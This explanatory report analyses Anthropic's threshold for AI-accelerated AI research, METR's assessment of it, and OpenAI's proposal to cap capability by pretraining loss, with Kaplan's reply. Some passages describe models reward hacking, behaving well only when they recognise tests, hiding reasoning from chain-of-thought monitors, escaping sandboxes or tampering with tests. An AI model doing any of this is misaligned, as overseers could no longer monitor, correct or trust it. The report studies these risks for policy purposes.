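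The earlier example of three skills with thresholds at 10, 14 and 20 units shows how faster progress affects a safety team. Suppose skill A is AI research, and every skill grows by two units a month instead of one once models reach A's threshold in month 10. The company still has a margin of 6 units, a test every three months, and one team that needs two months for each danger.

| Skill | Reaches threshold (month) | Test detects it | Safeguards ready | Skill is dangerous |
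|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (AI research) | 10 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| B | 12 | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 16 | 19 | 18 |

At the old pace, the team finished every safeguard at least a month early. Now it finishes all three late, and the time between the first threshold and the last has shrunk from ten months to five. If the pace quadrupled, B would cross its threshold in month 11 and C in the middle of month 12, and the company would discover all three skills at the same test.

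Reporting schedules go out of date in the same way. If the pace of progress doubles, the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports will bring as much progress as six to twelve months did before, and Anthropic would have to report every six weeks to three months to keep up. Preparing safeguards twice as fast would be harder. AI can help with that work, as Christiano hopes, but long laboratory trials would still be slow.

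### Two ways to cross the threshold

Under the version of the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic can cross the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, by which it means within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning two years' usual progress in one year.

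Anthropic uses two baselines for the usual pace of progress, the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further if it continues.

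Anthropic has rewritten this definition several times. The October 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, compared progress with the average for 2018 to early 2024. It also set a lower bar, which a model would meet if it could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The current policy no longer includes that bar. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had met the lower bar was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

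The July revision also excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas became harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI restored the old pace. AI would have doubled the pace compared with the alternative, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace had not risen and might well stay level. A company could therefore come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

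### Why doubled productivity is not enough

Anthropic stresses that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling what its researchers get done. In its illustration of a normal year, computing power triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that gain in one year.

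If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27. At the old rate, methods would take three years to improve that much (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, AI would have to triple the pace at which researchers improve their methods to double the overall pace of progress.

Tripling that pace would probably take more than tripled productivity, because researchers share a limited supply of computing power for experiments and find the easiest improvements first. People also overestimate their productivity when AI speeds up only part of their work. If AI makes a share *c* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

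1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

If a researcher spends half the day writing code, coding 12 times faster makes them only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double their overall speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has used similar reasoning to question how much faster research becomes when a company produces far more code, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

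### The February report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff about using Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had its own reasons to distrust such surveys. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

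METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Either would meet the threshold, and evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher is much weaker evidence against a large acceleration. On the February evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. Other readers were less able to judge the conclusion because Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished material, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

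METR published its review on May 8. By then, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for ten weeks, so the review settled a question about a model that was no longer the company's best.

### How a trend line shows acceleration

The system card for Mythos Preview, in April, contained the first public sign that the second route might matter. The scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had begun to rise faster. To measure a change like this, analysts fit a straight line to the scores of earlier models and let it bend at some date *t*₀. If the slope is *b* points a year before the bend and *b* + *c* after it, then

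acceleration = (*b* + *c*) / *b*

If progress speeds up from 10 points a year before the bend to 19 after it, the acceleration is 1.9. This figure depends heavily on where the analyst places the bend, which is why Anthropic's figures in April covered a wide range. When only a few models come after the bend, one unusually strong model can change the slope of the whole line.

One strong model can also produce a one-time jump that looks like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's models normally improve by 10 points a year, and the company gains an extra 9 points once. The total gain that year is 19 points, the same as if the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9. The company can tell the two apart only by testing later models. The next year's gain will be 10 points after a one-time jump and 19 after a lasting acceleration.

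In April, it was reasonable to guess that the jump was a one-time step. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the jump, considers whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with more computing power than the company's own trend would predict. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. The analysis speculates that training took about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, so this explanation was uncertain too. Another possibility was that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's.

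A trend can also speed up or slow down because the mix of things it measures changes. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic had come to make up more of the total. Similarly, capabilities could improve faster for a while because a company had shifted its effort to a faster-improving training method, whether or not AI was doing the research.

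### The August report

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on August 14 and covered the company's models up to July 15. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy. The company therefore based more of its argument on the pace of progress.

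According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. At that pace, two years' progress takes a year and about six days. Anthropic's statement was true, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers who worked on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

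Anthropic also grades how much of its AI research its models carry out, from no involvement to full autonomy, and this measure had moved much further. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, by August Claude was completing most of the task from a general instruction in 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached full autonomy in any area. This index may give earlier notice than benchmark scores because it tracks research in progress rather than the finished models. However, it doesn't measure how fast the work goes, so it can't show that progress has doubled.

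### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, and forecasts for a future model, and they interviewed about 15 people. METR published its findings on November 5.

In its main measurement, METR found that Anthropic's index scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

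Estimates had varied over the previous months, partly because they used different models and methods:

| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| August Risk Report, recalculated by METR | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's measurement, November | 1.9 |

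Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. They help to settle whether April's jump was a one-off. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in the newsletter thezvi that the released models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models don't fit this pattern. Anyone without access to the internal models would have had good reason to think progress was slower than it was.

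### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people and rarely contributing on its own.

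The 80% figure matters because the policy compares progress with what would have happened without AI. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, and AI would have made progress 2 / 1.2 = 1.7 times as fast. The pace would have to reach 2.4 to double that 1.2. At the top of METR's range, a pace of 3, the same share gives 3 / 1.4 = 2.1, which is enough. So METR's central estimate of "about twice as fast" does not by itself show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though METR's range includes paces high enough to meet it.

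People with access to much the same evidence disagreed on this point. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### Objections to the estimate

The index mostly covers well-specified tasks with easily checked answers. Much of research is deciding which question to ask and whether a result is meaningful, and outside testers had found Mythos Preview a poor judge of its own ideas. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. If models are improving more slowly at other tasks, the acceleration that matters for danger could be smaller than the index suggests.

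METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the earlier example, the pace rose from 10 points a year to 19, an acceleration of 1.9. If 13 points a year were a fairer baseline, the same current pace would be an acceleration of about 1.5.

The largest productivity estimates come from the weakest evidence, informal polls on Slack. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into the same gain for the company.

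The estimate could also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, and says the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact (its text is available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

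These objections are good reasons to doubt the figure of 1.9, but they are weaker evidence that Anthropic has time to spare. The company in the running example needs a margin of 5 units and has 6, so it can absorb an acceleration of at most 6 / 5 = 1.2, which is less than even METR's low figure of 1.3. The acceleration that a developer's safeguards can keep up with depends on its margin, and may be below or above 2.

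### What METR could not publish

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

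Anthropic's reason for withholding the details deserves some weight. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that they were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This problem is worse for automated research than for biology. A detailed explanation of why a company has sped up also shows others how to speed up, whereas a company can publish how well a model did in a biology trial without revealing how to build a weapon.

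METR's independence therefore matters. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. Its team also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and outsiders can't tell which side was right because most of that evidence is hidden.

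### The November filing

Anthropic had to warn investors about risks in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. The first version, filed on October 26, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, Anthropic added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

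The next day, Anthropic filed a third version, in which it determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner notes that this is compatible with the system card, because the system card's statement is about a single model, while the filing's is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it.

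McCandlish promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood under its policy. A month later, the analysis had not appeared publicly. The policy's schedule requires the next Risk Report by mid-February 2027.

### What follows from crossing

GovAI explains that at this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. One is ambitious security research, which it had started by April 2026. Another, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. The need for such records is growing quickly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or more than 20,000 that month. Anthropic warned investors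 that as AI speeds up the company's work, the company may lose sight of some processes in ways that people find hard to understand and control.

The policy's firmer duties apply to "highly capable" models, those Anthropic has concluded cross the threshold. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions. But the November decision was about future models, and Anthropic had just said that its newest released model did not qualify, so it is unclear whether a threshold met in this way triggers the review. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can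 make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good. If neither situation applies, Anthropic can announce that it has met its most consequential threshold and still not have to delay development.

### Is a forecast a better trigger?

The case for using a forecast is that scores show a speedup only months after it starts. Suppose models' scores typically fall within 3 points of a trend line that rises 14 points a year, as it has for the leading models on Epoch AI's index. If the pace doubles, scores pull ahead of the old line by 14 / 12, or about 1.2 points a month. The gap takes about five months to reach 6 points, which is twice the usual scatter and roughly enough for an analyst to be confident that the pace has changed. If the research behind each model took place three months before its scores came in, the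 company finds out about eight months after its research sped up. By then, at the doubled pace, it has done about 16 months' worth of research at the old rate.

A company that waits for proof will therefore act late, and the delay does the most harm when progress is speeding up. Acting on a forecast avoids this delay, just as Anthropic avoided it in 2025 by adopting stronger biology safeguards before it was sure they were needed. The idea of acting on forecasts predates November, since Anthropic's 2024 policy already covered progress that the company "observed or projected".

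The fix came late, however. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by July 15. If so, the declaration came almost four months later, and at twice the old pace, AI made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time. A forecast in April, when the Mythos Preview system card first publicly showed the faster trend, would have been more useful, though more likely to be wrong.

Using a forecast also makes the threshold much less valuable to outsiders. They can repeat a test of a released model, or at least dispute its results, but they can't do either with a forecast about unnamed models that rests on unpublished data. Anthropic could just as easily have used its discretion to decide that the threshold was still some way off. It had already found that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. In biology, the ambiguity was about what a model could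 do, but in automated research it also covers how fast the company was moving before, how fast it would be moving without AI, and what its next models will be like.

Anthropic could fix part of this without giving competitors a roadmap. It could publish its forecast as a range of index scores with dates, and let METR check it against the results. It could also add a lower threshold that depends less on reconstructing the past, such as the share of research that Claude leads. Anthropic already concedes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". A threshold of 10% of research led by Claude would have been crossed at some point between February and August, while the company was still reporting an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.

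## The proposal to limit AI by one general measure

Anthropic found it hard to say whether it had crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because AI companies have no agreed measure of progress. On November 22, 2026, twelve days after Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on their models' general capability, and that nobody pass a limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. The companies would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text.

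### Loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning and other later training then teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text before that later training. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

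loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave each correct token in turn a probability of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about three equally likely tokens. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.72, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

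In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out. He published losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
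| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative skills in hacking and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki thinks AI research could soon follow the same pattern as mathematics, where many results came quickly once the model was good enough. He writes that, as early as 2027, AI could produce similarly rapid advances in pretraining, faster than people learn to monitor the results.

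### A limit that needs no list of dangers

A capability threshold is based on a known danger, such as help with a biological weapon. Pachocki's limit would depend on how well people can oversee a model, so a company would not have to foresee a danger to be protected from it. If general ability drives many skills at once, as the strong general factor in test scores suggests, one limit could hold all of them back while safety teams catch up. The limit would also apply early, because a company knows a model's loss before reinforcement learning and well before it runs the kind of hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

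However, a company can't tell from a loss figure which skills to expect. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky made the same point about the graph, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The limits would therefore have to be based on guesses about where the next surprising abilities will appear. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is one such guess, but he did not propose it as the first limit, and he gave no number or date for that limit.

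The condition for passing a limit is even less definite. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. This gap seems to matter, since Anthropic set thresholds in advance and then could not tell whether its models had crossed them. Under Pachocki's plan, companies might agree exactly on a model's loss and still argue about whether monitoring had become good enough for them to continue.

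OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised a similar idea, a collective agreement to limit how much AI capability grows each year. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), their limits would rise as safety improved, but they too gave no number, deadline or referee.

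### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing the losses of his own company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss would leave out reinforcement learning, be easy to game, and push companies towards riskier training.

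Anthropic's data partly support Pachocki because they show a case where better prediction and greater general ability went together. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

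In several older models they did not, according to figures from Kaplan's reply in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points. The leading models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic's scale is close to it, the 22-point rise represents about 19 months of progress that a loss limit would have missed. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140.

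Epoch AI reports that models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year on its index, less than half as much as the leading models. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in thezvi that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and fell quickly only from GPT-5.3 onwards. A loss limit adopted in 2023 would have given almost no warning during one of the fastest periods of improvement on record.

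Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness. He wrote that step-by-step reasoning drastically improves a model without lowering its perplexity, and he wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against using loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose, but a weaker one against using it alongside other measurements.

### Scoring badly on purpose

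Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make a model predict the official test text slightly worse than it could. That is easier than making it predict better. For example, a company could leave some computer code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. The official loss would stay above the limit, but the finished model could be just as dangerous.

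The loss also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If a new method puts 9% more text into each token, the loss per token rises by about 9% even when the model predicts the text as well as before. That rise is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change at GPT-4o. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but companies also use different test texts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company uses its own data and units.

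In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief likewise says that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate. Comparability is the more serious problem, because a shared limit needs to track what a model can do more than whether its answers are true.

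Even with a common test, deciding how far apart to set the limits would be hard. Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 48% of the avoidable loss, and a further fall to 0.69 removes 44% of what is left. The two steps are about equally large by this measure, although the second lowers the loss by only about half as much. If the floor is 0.30, the same steps remove 25% and 15%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, limits at equal intervals would allow ever larger jumps in intelligence.

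### Which kind of training is more dangerous

Kaplan also worries that companies that reached a loss limit would rely mainly on reinforcement learning to keep improving their models. Reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat for higher scores when the tasks or scoring have flaws. OpenAI's training had rewarded some behaviour of this kind before the July attack. A loss limit could therefore slow general progress while making models less trustworthy.

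Anthropic's recent system cards offer some support. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same low score as one that always behaves well.

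If pretraining makes models harder to monitor, there is a good case for limiting it until better monitors exist, and Kaplan partly accepts this argument. Models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning reveals less of it. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contained when asked to. Kaplan's answer is to strengthen the separate models that monitor for misbehaviour as the models they monitor improve. He expects this to help catch specific acts, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with a test.

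He would replace the single loss limit with several measures:

- benchmarks of finished models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors based inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one

The benchmarks would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But a company can run them only after most of the training, whereas it can measure loss much earlier. It could use loss to decide whether to begin reinforcement learning, and benchmark scores to decide whether to continue.

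### Limits on computing power

An older idea is to limit how much computing power a company may use to train a model, but a fixed limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have restricted them. Loss is a better measure in this respect because it falls when pretraining methods improve, even without more computing power.

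Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the total computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. This limit would also cover reinforcement learning. Deciding what counts is difficult because companies would have a reason to relabel their work as safety research. The simplest solution is to count everything a company does, but then safety research and other work would have to share the same allowance. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capability work.

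### Limiting speed instead of height

Pachocki's proposal followed several months of public appeals for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in early September that executives and researchers increasingly doubted they could slow the race safely on their own. Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that Pachocki had just published an essay, "An Alien Mind", arguing that companies could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

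On September 12, the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. He wanted evaluators to have employee-like access inside companies, democratic governments and industry to control the pace jointly, and coordination with China on safety to take place while export controls continued. Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis backed him the same day. On September 29, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*.

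In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposes a law built on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set a speed limit, to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of the most advanced AI more broadly. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with exemptions for safety and security work. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

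A waiting period caps the number of generations in a year, however fast AI does the research. Even with instant training, a chain of models that each help to build the next could have at most four generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait. A waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. A loss limit caps how good a model can become at prediction, but lets a company reach that cap as quickly as it likes.

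The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such limits, officials would need a scale on which one point always means the same amount of progress, like a degree on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. A limit on the level of ability requires less precise measurement, because officials only need to know which of two models is more capable. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 shows that even this ranking is sometimes wrong when it is based on loss.

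### Doubts about the motives and the lead over China

Slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, which gives it a commercial reason to want a common rule. OpenAI admits that its September pause made it less competitive, and Infobae notes that OpenAI's call for shared limits came as the company's revenue reportedly stalled. This commercial interest is a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the rule, but it doesn't affect whether the rule would make AI safer. An agreement between competitors also carries legal risks. Six days after the September essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had agreed to hold back improvements to their products.

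Others doubt that outsiders could check what the companies do. Anthropic says it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the public never saw the original date. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the delay and the 14-day wait. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have had less access than employees, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

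Competition with China limits Amodei's own plan, since he thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Without a number, any lead can seem too small, and fear of China can postpone the slowdown indefinitely. Within the United States, Trump has also opposed broad restrictions on AI development, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* says this could bring a clash with the incoming Democratic Congress.

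### Separate thresholds, one limit, or both

In the earlier example of three skills, the safety team finished two of its three safeguards late when the thresholds lay at 10, 10.5 and 11 units. A general limit at 10 would have held all three skills at that level for the six months the team needed to build three safeguards at two months each. But when the thresholds lay at 10, 14 and 20, the team finished every safeguard on time without a halt, so a six-month halt would have had no benefit.

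With either design, the company could stop at the general limit and test for each danger directly. If the tests showed that the other two skills were still 4 and 10 units away, it would need to wait at most two months for the first set of safeguards. If they were half a unit and one unit away, it would wait the full six months.

| Design | Failure it guards against | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
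| Separate thresholds | One skill runs ahead of the rest, for example through specialised training | Several skills arrive at once, or a danger is missing from the list |
| One general limit | Many skills rise together, including unlisted ones, and overwhelm the safety team | One skill becomes dangerous while general ability stays below the limit |
| Both | Either of these patterns | Training creates an unlisted skill without moving the general measure |

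One failure remains even when a company uses both designs, and the choice of general measure matters most there. If the measure is loss, both designs could miss any unlisted skill that comes from reinforcement learning. A benchmark index of finished models would catch more of these skills, but only those that also raise scores on ordinary tests.

A company that uses both designs must also decide what to do when they disagree. If a model is below the general limit but fails a biology test, the company should add the biology safeguards anyway, because a direct test is better evidence about that danger than an average. The general limit adds protection against dangers nobody has listed only when a model exceeds it but passes every direct test. The company will be tempted to treat that result as a false alarm, but if it waives the limit whenever the direct tests look reassuring, it loses the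 added protection.
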